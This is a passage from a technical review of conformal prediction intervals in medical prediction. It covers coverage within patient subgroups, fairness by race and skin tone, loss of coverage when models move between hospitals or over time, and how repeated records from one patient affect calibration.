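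A natural compromise is to require 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to get this is to raise the overall target to 99%. At most 1% of patients are then missed, and even if they all belong to one such group, they are at most a tenth of it. In general, to get coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of patients, this method needs an overall target of 1 − αδ. With normally distributed errors, raising the target from 90% to 99% makes the intervals 57% wider. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this. The problem is that "every group" includes groups nobody would name, such as an arbitrary scatter of patients who happen to be hard to predict.

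Guarantees for a limited collection of groups are still possible. A hospital can list the groups in advance or consider only groups of similar patients, meaning those within some distance of a given profile. For groups of similar patients, the crude method is again the best available if there are more than twice as many features as patients, as can happen with genetic data. When patients greatly outnumber features, Barber and colleagues can improve on the crude method by giving each patient the largest q of any sufficiently large group they belong to. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes other relaxed goals that researchers have pursued, some of which need extra assumptions about the scores.

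### Intervals that adapt to the patient

Two popular methods vary the width of the interval from patient to patient. Both often make coverage more even across patients, but they guarantee only marginal coverage.

Difficulty scaling, the idea behind the hybrid intervals for hospital stays, uses a second model, s, to predict the size of the first model's error:

- score: |Y − f(X)| / s(X)
- interval: f(x) ± q · s(x)

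If q is 2, a patient with an expected error of one day gets an interval of ±2 days, and one with an expected error of four days gets ±8 days. If s is accurate, patients of all kinds will have similar coverage, but nothing ensures that s is accurate.

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) point out in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* that s usually has to be estimated from training residuals. If a neural network fits its training patients almost perfectly, those residuals are close to zero for everyone and are of little use for identifying which new patients will be hard to predict. Calibration still produces the right overall coverage by making q large, but the interval widths vary less between patients than they should. If the errors are equally spread for all patients, estimating s adds noise and widens the intervals.

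Conformalized quantile regression, which the blood-pressure study used, avoids training residuals because its two models, lo and hi, predict the limits directly. To learn the 95th percentile, hi pays a penalty of 0.95 for each unit by which an outcome exceeds its prediction, and only 0.05 for each unit by which an outcome falls short. This pushes the prediction up until about 5% of outcomes lie above it. The conformal step then uses:

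- score: the larger of lo(X) − Y and Y − hi(X)
- interval: lo(x) − q to hi(x) + q

Suppose the models give 2 to 9 days for one patient and 4 to 30 days for another, and the correction q is 1 day. The intervals become 1 to 10 days and 3 to 31 days. Every patient gets the same correction, so if the original range was much too narrow for only one kind of patient, the correction won't be enough for those patients.

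Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 datasets with a 90% target. With neural networks, the average width was 2.16 for fixed-width intervals, 1.81 with difficulty scaling and 1.40 with conformalized quantile regression. Overall coverage was about 90% for all three. Narrower intervals at the same coverage suggest that the widths track difficulty better, but these averages don't measure coverage within any group. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, prove that conformalized quantile regression intervals are efficient in large samples under additional assumptions.

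### Does PCS-UQ cover subgroups better?

*PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) claims that its method often reaches its target coverage within subgroups where conformal methods fail. The method fits several kinds of model, keeps the most accurate ones and refits them to 1,000 bootstrap samples. For each case, it takes the range of the middle 90% of the predictions, then stretches all the ranges by the same factor until 90% of the known outcomes fall inside.

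The researchers used 17 datasets and a 90% coverage target. They split each dataset into subgroups by the feature a random forest ranked most important, such as floor area for houses in Miami or smoking for insurance customers. They show subgroup results for seven datasets. In each, at least one of the three conformal methods also reached the target in every subgroup, usually with wider intervals. But no method did so in all seven. Fixed-width intervals fell short in three, difficulty-scaled intervals in three others, and a majority vote over several models in one.

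This is decent evidence that the method adapts well, but it doesn't show that conformal prediction generally fails in subgroups. The comparison left out conformalized quantile regression and group-wise calibration, the two most obvious competitors. When Agarwal and colleagues widened their ranges by adding a fixed amount instead of multiplying by a common factor, coverage was too low for houses larger than 2,850 square feet. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from scaling, which difficulty-scaled conformal intervals also use. Their proof guarantees only marginal coverage, and it applies to a modified version of the method with a separate calibration set. None of the seven datasets records clinical outcomes.

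### Guarantees for chosen groups

Group-wise calibration does change the guarantee. It works for age bands or sexes much as it does for diagnoses. Each group g has its own threshold, q_g, from its own calibration patients, and a new patient in the group gets the interval f(x) ± q_g. The guarantee is then

P(Y ∈ C(X) | patient in g) ≥ 1 − α.

For groups based on age and sex, the hospital knows a new patient's group before it knows the diagnosis, so it needs only one threshold per patient. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends coverage guarantees to groups that depend on both features and outcomes, such as older patients with melanoma.

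The groups can't overlap, which is awkward because a 70-year-old woman is both a woman and over 65. Making a separate group for every combination quickly leaves too few calibration patients in each. Five characteristics with three levels each give 243 groups.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, solve this by treating coverage as a balance. With a 90% target, give each covered patient +0.1 and each missed patient −0.9. If coverage is exactly 90%, the average is zero. Now let w(x) be a weight that counts some patients more than others. Conditional coverage is right for every profile exactly when

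E[w(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every weighting w,

where 1{…} is 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Weighting everyone equally gives marginal coverage, while a weight of 1 for women and 0 for men gives coverage among women. Since no useful method can satisfy the equation for every weighting, the researchers require it only for a chosen family, such as all combinations of a finite list of groups.

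Their method replaces the single number q with a threshold that depends on the patient:

1. Take a possible outcome y for the new patient and calculate its score.
2. Add this score to the n calibration scores, and fit a quantile regression that predicts the 90th percentile of the scores from group membership.
3. Keep y if its score is no larger than the threshold that the regression gives the new patient.

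The analyst repeats this for every possible y, which a computational shortcut makes practical. The regression sets the threshold so that at most about 10% of the scores in each listed group lie above it. Because the fit treats the new patient the same way as every other patient, coverage is at least 90% in every listed group, even if the groups overlap.

If the scores are continuous, coverage in a group exceeds the target by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of patients, where n is the number of calibration patients. With a 90% target, 20 groups and 10,000 calibration patients, coverage in a group with 10% of the patients is at most 92%. With 1,000 calibration patients, the upper limit is above 100%, so it places no limit on how wide the intervals might be. A randomised version of the method has exactly 90% coverage in each group.

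The weights can also vary smoothly. A weighting that peaks at age 80 and falls off on either side guarantees coverage averaged over patients near that age. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the analyst has to choose the family of weightings in advance and that the prediction sets can be larger.

| Method | Values included for features x | Guaranteed coverage |
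|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, fixed width | f(x) ± q | Marginal |
| Difficulty scaling | f(x) ± q · s(x) | Marginal |
| Conformalized quantile regression | lo(x) − q to hi(x) + q | Marginal |
| Group-wise calibration | f(x) ± q_g | Within each separate group |
| Gibbs and colleagues | every y whose score is within the patient's threshold | Within each chosen group or weighting |

All these guarantees still average over calibration sets, so a hospital that calibrates once can be unlucky in any of its groups.

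### Coverage by race in health-care use

The clearest test of group-wise calibration uses the 2016 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, as one of the jackknife+ experiments did. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, again predicted health-care use on a logarithmic scale, this time comparing 9,640 non-white and 6,016 white respondents. They call their goal equalized coverage, meaning the same target level in each protected group. The target was 90%, and the results are averages over 40 random splits:

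| Neural-network method | Non-white: coverage and width | White: coverage and width |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed width, pooled calibration | 92.0%, 2.91 | 87.1%, 2.91 |
| Mean prediction, group-wise calibration | 90.4%, 2.74 | 90.2%, 3.15 |
| Quantile regression, pooled calibration | 90.5%, 2.53 | 89.4%, 3.08 |
| Quantile regression, group-wise calibration | 90.2%, 2.53 | 90.1%, 3.10 |

With pooled calibration and a fixed width, coverage was 4.9 points lower for white respondents than for other respondents, because white respondents' use of services was harder to predict. Group-wise calibration removed the gap by widening their intervals and narrowing everyone else's. Quantile regression closed most of the gap without separate thresholds, because it had learned to give white respondents wider intervals. No theorem guarantees that it will do the same on other datasets.

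None of these intervals is very informative. A width of 3.15 means that, on the original scale, the upper limit plus 1 is about 23 times the lower limit plus 1.

Equal coverage between two groups can also hide differences within them. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024) repeats the experiment on another panel of the survey. Group-wise calibration reduced coverage for white people whose other characteristics made them seem less likely to be white. The paper's method restored their coverage to around 90%, but with much longer intervals.

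### Skin tone, age and ancestry

*Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) used 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, labelled by skin tone from type 1 (lightest) to type 6 (darkest). Compared with ordinary adaptive sets at a 90% coverage target, group-wise calibration reduced the paper's measure of the coverage gap between skin types from 2.6 points to 2.4, but increased the gap in set size from 3.5 labels to 9.7.

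There was little under-coverage to fix. The true gap may be smaller than 2.6 points, because the paper's formula adds the differences between all pairs of groups and divides by the number of groups, not the number of pairs. Type 6 makes up only about 4% of the photographs, or roughly 660, so chance could also explain much of the gap.

The patients with the lightest and darkest skin got the largest prediction sets. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because malignant lesions are more common in the lightest skin (type 1) and photographs of the darkest (type 6) are scarce. Some of the increase could also be noise, because thresholds are less stable in small groups and, with 114 possible labels, a slightly higher threshold can add many improbable ones.

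Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) present conformal prediction as a way to measure fairness, but they don't report coverage by age, sex or ethnicity. They used an 80% target, with 1,488 calibration images and 4,654 test images of mostly white patients. In every age band, they report, the true diagnosis was among the two most probable labels in the prediction set 80% to 100% of the time. Coverage counts every label in the set, so it could not be lower than that. Overall coverage should then have been well above 80%, yet they say that observed and expected coverage coincided. Perhaps they counted the network's top two labels whether or not the set included them, in which case the figures measure accuracy, not coverage.

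The study's comparison by ethnicity is weaker still, because the Asian patients come from a different dataset, with 12 diagnoses instead of 8 and a separately trained classifier. Those differences alone may explain why their prediction sets usually contained several labels, while most sets for the other dataset contained one or two.

*Uncertainty in Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (Millar, Arnn and colleagues, 2024) simulated patients from seven racial groups and gave each group an arbitrary effect on risk. With 1,200 simulated patients, the smaller groups were over-represented among the tenth of predictions with the lowest confidence. This was much less apparent with 12,000 patients.

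The study calibrated each group separately, which explains part of this pattern. The smallest group had 0.2% of the patients, or about two people in the smaller sample. With two calibration patients, a conformal method can't exclude any label at a target above 67%, so its confidence is low however good the model is. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about race and breast cancer, and it did not measure coverage. It supports the researchers' advice to base the sample size on the smallest group.

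### Is equal coverage fair?

Lower coverage and wider intervals are different problems. If a group's 90% intervals have only 63% coverage, doctors will trust them too much. Intervals that do have 90% coverage but are twice as wide as other patients' are as reliable as claimed, but less useful to doctors.

Equalized coverage fixes only the first problem, and it can make the second more visible. Romano and colleagues accept that unequal widths may look unfair, but argue that hiding the difference would be worse. The difference shows where the model's predictions are less certain, and seeing it may prompt people to collect more data or measure better predictors. That seems right as a matter of honesty, but a patient with a long list of possible diagnoses may still face more biopsies or a longer wait, which better calibration can't prevent. Equalizing also lowers coverage for groups that were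 above the target. In the survey, coverage for non-white respondents fell from 92.0% to 90.4%.

Group-wise calibration also requires knowing each patient's group, and the law sometimes forbids decision-makers to use characteristics such as race. Romano and colleagues argue that ignoring race doesn't prevent discrimination and that group labels make it possible to check for unequal performance. Some newer methods don't need the new patient's group label. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) aims to reach the target even in the group with the lowest coverage. On the survey data, it came close. Sets trained and calibrated only on white respondents also roughly reached the target, but they were extremely wide. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) calibrates among people with similar predictions, which protects unnamed groups only if the spread of outcomes depends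 strongly on the prediction.

Separate thresholds may not help small groups. With 100 calibration patients in each of two groups, each group's coverage has a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the two will typically differ by about 3.4 points after a single calibration. This is more than the gap that Lu and colleagues set out to remove. In the survey, each group had thousands of calibration cases, and chance differences were well below one point.

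A hospital that checks coverage group by group also has to allow for chance in its test set. Suppose it checks 20 separate groups with 50 test patients each, and true coverage is 90% in all of them. There is about a 70% chance that at least one group will show coverage of 82% or lower, so the hospital should recheck a low figure on new patients before changing that group's intervals.

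## What happens at another hospital or in a later year?

Prediction intervals calibrated on one hospital's patients may lose their coverage guarantee at another hospital. If the model predicts length of stay, for example, the second hospital may admit older patients, use different laboratory equipment, see some diseases more often, or discharge people under different rules. Any of these differences can change the size of the model's errors, which breaks exchangeability, the assumption behind the guarantee. The same can happen at the first hospital a few years later.

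Modest changes in a model's errors can lower coverage substantially. If errors are normally distributed and their spread is 1.5 times as large at the second hospital, the coverage of a 90% interval falls to 73%. If the spread stays the same but predictions are now too low by an average of one standard deviation, coverage falls to 74%. Errors can also shrink, which raises coverage and leaves the intervals wider than necessary.

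Researchers classify distribution shift by what changes and what stays the same:

- Covariate shift: the features X change, but patients with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes. For example, the second hospital has more 80-year-olds, who stay as long as similar 80-year-olds did at the first.
- Label shift: the outcomes Y change in frequency, but patients with a given outcome look the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, consider this reasonable when diseases cause symptoms. A pandemic, for instance, can make a disease more common without changing its symptoms.
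- A change in the link between X and Y (often called concept shift): patients with the same features have different outcomes. A new treatment may shorten stays, or a laboratory may switch to a test on which the same reading means something else.

A hospital can correct for the first two using new patients whose outcomes it doesn't yet know, but if the link has changed, it needs patients with known outcomes. Moving a model between hospitals usually involves some of each kind of change.

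### A kidney model that failed in Boston

The largest loss of coverage comes from Eniolade (2026), *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*. The study trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease (CKD) using the records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. It used 279 patients for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing. It then applied the models to 97 patients from a Boston hospital in the public demonstration version of the MIMIC-IV database, of whom only 23 (23.7%) had CKD. The target coverage was 90%.

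| Model | Coverage, Indian test patients | Coverage, Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 22.7% |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% |

Logistic regression gave each of the 97 Boston patients exactly one label, and its coverage equals the share of those patients who have CKD. The simplest explanation is that it labelled every patient as having CKD.

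Eniolade attributes the fall in coverage to the difference in disease frequency, the missing features and an Indian dataset that was too easy to classify. Disease frequency can't explain much of the fall. The random forest's prediction sets missed the true diagnosis for only two of the 61 Indian test patients. Even if both were among the 23 without CKD, coverage in that group would be 91%, and combining the two groups in Boston's proportions would give overall coverage of 93%.

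The features are a more likely cause. Seven of the 24 were absent from the Boston data, so the study filled them in with typical Indian values. Other features may not have matched between the two datasets. The Indian records grade albumin in urine from 0 to 5, and a high grade suggests kidney damage. Hospital laboratory tables more often record albumin in blood, where about 4 grams per decilitre is healthy. If the study fed blood values into the models, healthy people would have looked seriously ill.

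Something like this must have gone wrong, because the models ranked the Boston patients little better than chance. The study calculated the Boston diagnoses from blood creatinine, which was also one of the models' inputs, so the task should have been fairly easy for a working model.

Eniolade calls the comparison a stress test and says it does not estimate performance in real deployment, which seems right. It shows what can happen when someone connects a model to data it wasn't built for. That is a real risk but an unusually severe one, and a hospital would soon notice a model that diagnosed everybody. Another warning sign was that XGBoost returned empty sets for 53% of the Boston patients, compared with 3% in India. A hospital can count empty sets without waiting for outcomes, but logistic regression returned none in Boston, so their absence isn't reassuring.

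### Coverage across 82 intensive care hospitals

A more ordinary change of hospital can leave overall coverage close to its target. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted death in hospital from data collected during the first day of intensive care. They split 106,488 records from 82 hospitals so that training, calibration and testing used different hospitals. With a 90% target and a single threshold for all patients, average coverage over ten such splits of the hospitals was 89.6% for logistic regression, 89.5% for XGBoost and 89.8% for a neural network. In a similar test across six care units of one hospital, with 58,879 patients, coverage was between 88.1% and 90.4%.

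The study was mainly about missing measurements. Doctors order some tests only for some patients, and hospitals differ in what they record. For each division of the hospitals, the researchers picked the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals, which was either urine output or bicarbonate. They compared coverage for patients with and without that measurement. In the group further from the target, coverage was off by an average of 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Calibrating the two groups separately reduced this to between 1.7 and 2.6 points.

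That did little for groups defined by other measurements. Across the 83 to 106 measurements they checked, the worst group was still off by 8 to 12 points. Calibrating within thirds of predicted risk worked better. The worst group was then off by 2.0 to 4.5 points, although this method doesn't guarantee coverage for groups defined by missing measurements.

Averages over several hospitals can also hide errors within each one. In an example that You and colleagues constructed, one hospital has 80% coverage for patients with a measurement and 100% for those without it, and a second hospital has the reverse. If the hospitals are the same size, both groups have 90% coverage overall, but neither group has 90% coverage in either hospital. In the real data, the benefit of separate calibration was smaller when the researchers assessed each hospital on its own. It was about half a point for logistic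 regression and close to zero for the neural network. For XGBoost, separate calibration led to a loss of 0.2 points, which could be chance.

XGBoost's prediction sets included death for only 15.5% of the patients who died, while coverage for survivors was 97.1%. Overall coverage stayed close to 90% because only about one patient in ten died. If mortality rose to 20% and coverage for each outcome stayed the same, overall coverage would fall to 81% (0.8 × 97.1% + 0.2 × 15.5%). Setting separate thresholds for each combination of risk group and outcome raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but the sets for 63.7% of patients then included both death and survival.

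### Weighting the calibration patients

When only the features have changed, an analyst can make the old calibration set resemble the new hospital by counting some patients more than others. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each patient a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = (how common features x are at the new hospital) / (how common they are in the calibration population).

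The new patient also gets a weight, which is assigned to an infinitely large error because the patient's actual error is unknown. The threshold q is the smallest calibration error at which the running total of the weights, ordered by error, reaches 1 − α of the total weight. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose that four of the 19 calibration errors in the earlier length-of-stay example belong to patients over 75. These patients make up 20% of the old population and 40% of the new one, so each has a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. Younger patients each have a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

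| Errors in days | Age group | Weight of each | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1.9 (12 patients) | younger | 0.75 | 9.00 |
| 2.2 | older | 2 | 11.00 |
| 2.4 and 2.8 | younger | 0.75 | 12.50 |
| 3.1 | older | 2 | 14.50 |
| 3.6 | younger | 0.75 | 15.25 |
| 4.5 | older | 2 | 17.25 |
| 9.0 | older | 2 | 19.25 |

A new younger patient brings the total weight to 20. With an 80% target, the running total must reach 16, which it does at 4.5 days, so q is 4.5 days. A new older patient brings the total weight to 21.25, so the running total must reach 17, and q is again 4.5 days. Without weights, q was 3.1 days. The intervals get wider because the new hospital has more of the patients whose stays are hard to predict.

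The full 1 − α coverage guarantee holds if the analyst knows the true density ratio and outcomes depend on the features in the same way at both hospitals. The calibration set must also come from a population that includes every kind of patient the new hospital sees. If that population has no children, for example, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

Uneven weights also reduce the effective number of patients. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that gives 19.25²/24.44, or about 15 patients instead of 19, so coverage varies more from one calibration to the next.

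Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, oversampling some kinds of test case. With a 90% target, the ordinary intervals had 82.2% coverage on the altered test set and the weighted ones had 90.8%. But the researchers had created the shift themselves, so they knew the true weights.

A hospital has to estimate the density ratios used as weights from the features of a large number of new patients, which is hard when there are many features. In *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) estimated these ratios for EEG brain recordings and found that weighting gave no better coverage than ordinary conformal prediction. You and colleagues tried a simpler ratio, based only on how often one measurement was missing. Across the 82 hospitals, it changed the average coverage gap between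 groups by no more than a tenth of a point. That isn't surprising, since the weights correct only the sizes of the two groups, which still shared a threshold.

### When a disease becomes more or less common

Under label shift, the weights depend on the diagnosis instead of the features. If a disease affects 20% of the calibration population and 40% of the new one, patients with the disease again get a weight of 2 and the others get 0.75. The new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate a separate threshold for each possible label and give the new patient that label's weight each time.

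The analyst needs to know how common each diagnosis is at the new hospital, but can estimate this without diagnosing any patients there. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it, and flags 26% of all patients at the new hospital. If a share p of the new hospital's patients have the disease, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, so p is 20%. This works only if the classifier's error rates for each diagnosis are the same at both hospitals, as label shift assumes.

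The weighted sets have the full coverage guarantee if the true class frequencies are used. When the frequencies are estimated, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove only that coverage approaches the target as the samples used for estimation grow. In a simulation with three classes, the coverage of ordinary conformal sets fell below the target after the class frequencies changed, and both true and estimated weights restored it. On real wine-quality data, estimated weights did slightly worse than true ones.

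Calibrating each diagnosis separately avoids the problem. If coverage is 90% for every diagnosis, it is 90% for any mixture of them, so nobody has to estimate their frequencies. The drawbacks are larger prediction sets and the need for enough calibration patients with each diagnosis.

### Recalibrating on local patients

A hospital that can collect outcomes from its own patients can keep the model and recalibrate the intervals on those patients. This restores the coverage guarantee for future patients like them, whatever caused the shift.

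Mehrtens and colleagues tested this with CAMELYON17, a set of microscope slides from five medical centres on which experts had marked tumours. They cut 50 slides into square patches, trained networks to recognise tumour tissue on slides from three centres, and calibrated on 1,000 patches. Coverage met its targets on test patches from those three centres but not on patches from the other two. It also missed its targets when the researchers resampled the same test patches to change the proportion with tumour. After they recalibrated on 1,000 patches from the two new centres, coverage there met its targets. They show these results only as curves, so the exact size of the losses is unclear.

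The figure of 1,000 local images makes the repair look more impressive than it is. If the centres contributed equally, the two new ones had about 20 slides between them, and patches from the same slides probably appeared in both the calibration and test sets. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well the repair would work for the next patient at those centres.

In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) used gene activity in the blood to predict death among 936 sepsis patients from four earlier studies. They held out each study in turn and used the other three for training and calibration. With a 90% target, logistic regression on 7,660 genes had average coverage of 56.4%. The paper's two summaries of the gaps between coverage and target imply that coverage was above 90% in at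 least one study and averaged about 43% or less in the rest. When the researchers calibrated on the held-out study instead, coverage came close to 90%.

Shukla and colleagues also found average coverage of 91.0% without local calibration when they replaced the genes with 50 scores, each summarising a group of related genes. A regression with thousands of predictors and a few hundred patients can become extremely confident, which may not be justified on data from elsewhere. The simpler model was less confident, and they note that such models often returned larger sets. Neither model predicted death well, though. A patient who died had only about a 55% chance of getting a higher predicted risk than one who survived, compared with 50% from guessing.

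Local recalibration restores coverage without making the model more accurate. Suppose a kidney model's predictions at the Boston hospital are unrelated to the disease. A set containing only "no CKD" would be right for 76.3% of patients, so to reach 90% coverage, the hospital would have to give at least 58% of patients both labels. Fixing the inputs or retraining the model would be better.

### How much coverage can drift cost?

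A local calibration set also goes out of date. The most recent patients probably resemble the next one most, but using only those patients leaves few errors to calibrate with. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping older patients but giving them less weight. The analyst fixes weights between 0 and 1 in advance, for example by multiplying the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time, and gives the new patient a weight of 1.

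They prove that the loss of coverage, compared with 1 − α, is at most

Σ wᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where the sums run over the calibration patients. Z is the full sequence of patients, including the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new patient and patient i swapped. The letter d stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the patients are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing, every distance is zero and no coverage is lost. If patients are independent, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions that patient i and the new patient come from.

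For example, suppose a hospital has 50 recent calibration patients at a distance of 0.02 and 50 older ones at a distance of 0.20:

| Weight of each older patient | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed coverage, 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 points | 70.2% |
| 0.1 | 6.8 points | 83.2% |
| 0 | 3.9 points | 86.1% |

These are worst cases, and actual losses in coverage may be much smaller. A tighter version of the bound depends only on differences in the residuals, so a change in features that the model ignores does not affect it. Dropping the older patients gives the best bound here, but it leaves only 50 calibration patients, so coverage would vary more from one calibration to another.

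Hospitals don't know these distances, so they can't use the bound to certify a particular set of intervals. But the bound does explain why giving less weight to old data helps, and why a slight drift can cause only a slight loss of coverage. If nothing has changed, fixed weights keep the full guarantee, whereas badly estimated density ratios can lower coverage that was correct to begin with. In a published test on Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% coverage for a long period, while the weighted ones stayed close to 90%.

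### Adjusting α after each miss

A hospital can also watch how often its intervals miss and widen or narrow them in response. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value that changes after each patient:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed patient t and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. With a 90% target and their choice of γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so αₜ stays roughly steady only when the intervals miss about one patient in ten.

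This needs no assumption about how the data change. When αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, which pushes αₜ back up. When it rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, which pushes it down. Since αₜ can never wander far, the misses have to average out. Over T patients, the share missed differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting value. If that is 0.1 and γ is 0.005, the limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 1.8 points after 10,000. Raising γ to 0.05 brings it down to 1.9 points after 1,000 patients, but then a single miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, and the widths swing sharply from patient to patient.

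The guarantee applies to average coverage over time, not to any one patient. Needlessly wide intervals in March can offset a run of misses in January. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility, and it kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis. However, they had new prices every day, and many clinical outcomes arrive less often.

Each adjustment needs the patient's outcome. If outcomes arrive D patients late, the same proof gives a limit that is larger by D/T. With 10,000 patients and a delay of 500, the limit rises from 1.8 to 6.8 percentage points. The delay is short for length of stay, since by day 14 it is known whether a patient stayed longer than a 13-day upper bound. For cancer recurrence within five years, each correction would be based on patients treated five years earlier.

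Delays can also bias the adjustments. A patient who goes home on day 3 counts as a success on day 3, but one who stays for 20 days doesn't count as a miss until day 14. A hospital that updates αₜ as results come in will therefore see too many successes at first. It can avoid this by processing patients in order of admission, even if it has to wait for some outcomes. Local recalibration has the same weakness, because patients whose outcomes are already known tend to be those with short stays or early events. Some outcomes are never observed, for example when doctors take biopsies only from patients the model classifies as high-risk.

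### Many records from one patient

Treating repeated records as separate patients can ruin calibration even within the same hospital. Suppose nine patients have one clinic visit each and a tenth has 91. Pooling the 100 errors gives a q that depends almost entirely on the tenth patient, so it is a poor guide to the errors for a new patient.

All of a patient's records should therefore go into only one of the training, calibration and test sets. The EEG study by Chatterjee and colleagues shows why. They classified segments of recordings into six types of event, first splitting the segments at random and then testing on separate patients. With separate test patients, every conformal method they tried fell well short of its target coverage. The shortfall was smaller when the task was to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones.

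The researchers attribute this to distribution shift between patients. But differences between patients don't violate exchangeability if the patients come from one population and the calibration patients are as new to the model as the test patients. In this study, the training and calibration segments came from the same group of patients. If some patients contributed to both, the network had already been fitted to their data, and the calibration errors would be too small for the same reason that training residuals are.

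In the study's main results, ordinary conformal prediction had 53% coverage with an 80% target, while a method that calibrates each segment on similar ones had 87%. Both figures come from the random split, which should make calibration and test segments exchangeable and give ordinary conformal prediction about 80% coverage. Differences between patients can't explain a 27-point shortfall under a random split, so an error in the split or the code seems more likely.

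After splitting by patient, the analyst still has to reduce each calibration patient to one score. A simple way is to pick one record per patient at random, and the guarantee then applies to a randomly chosen record from a new patient. You and colleagues did this in the single-hospital part of their study, reducing 85,181 intensive care stays to 58,879, one for each patient. The analyst can also summarise all of a patient's records, for example by the largest error.

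Brodeur and colleagues used such summaries in their radiotherapy study. They also considered calibrating each voxel position separately across patients. This would be valid, but the intervals would mean little because the same position may lie inside one patient's head and outside another's body.

They narrowed the intervals that only had to be right for at least 90% of a patient's voxels by calibrating parts of the body separately, still with one score per patient for each part. They also scaled the widths by how much 16 separately trained networks disagreed at each voxel. The median widths, in gray, were:

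| Part of the body | One threshold | Threshold for each part | Threshold for each part, with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour target | 17.9 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Organs at risk | 17.9 | 15.4 | 14.6 |
| Rest of the body | 17.7 | 19.2 | 12.6 |

In each part, the intervals met their standard for 89% to 91% of patients, against a target of 90%. The three guarantees are separate, so the chance that all three hold for one patient could be as low as 70%. Scaling was counterproductive when the score was a patient's largest error, because a single voxel with a large error and little disagreement between networks was enough to raise the threshold for the whole body. Without separate thresholds, the intervals for organs at risk covered the entire range from 0 to 80 gray.

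The standard deviation of coverage across random splits in the study was 4 to 7 percentage points. The earlier formula predicts this much variation for 50 calibration and 50 test patients, whereas millions of independent voxels should produce far less.

Brodeur and colleagues point out another limit of voxel-by-voxel intervals. A treatment plan may sacrifice one salivary gland to spare the other. Intervals that allow for either choice include both high and low doses at each gland, so they also allow a plan that damages both, which no doctor would accept.

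Patients cluster within hospitals much as voxels cluster within patients. An analyst who wanted to guarantee coverage at a hospital that supplied no calibration data would have to treat hospitals as the exchangeable units. Each hospital's score could be the prediction error that 90% of its patients stay within. Finite intervals with a 90% chance of covering at least 90% of patients at the next hospital would then require at least nine calibration hospitals. The study by You and colleagues had more than 10,000 calibration records in each split of its data, but they came from only about eight hospitals.
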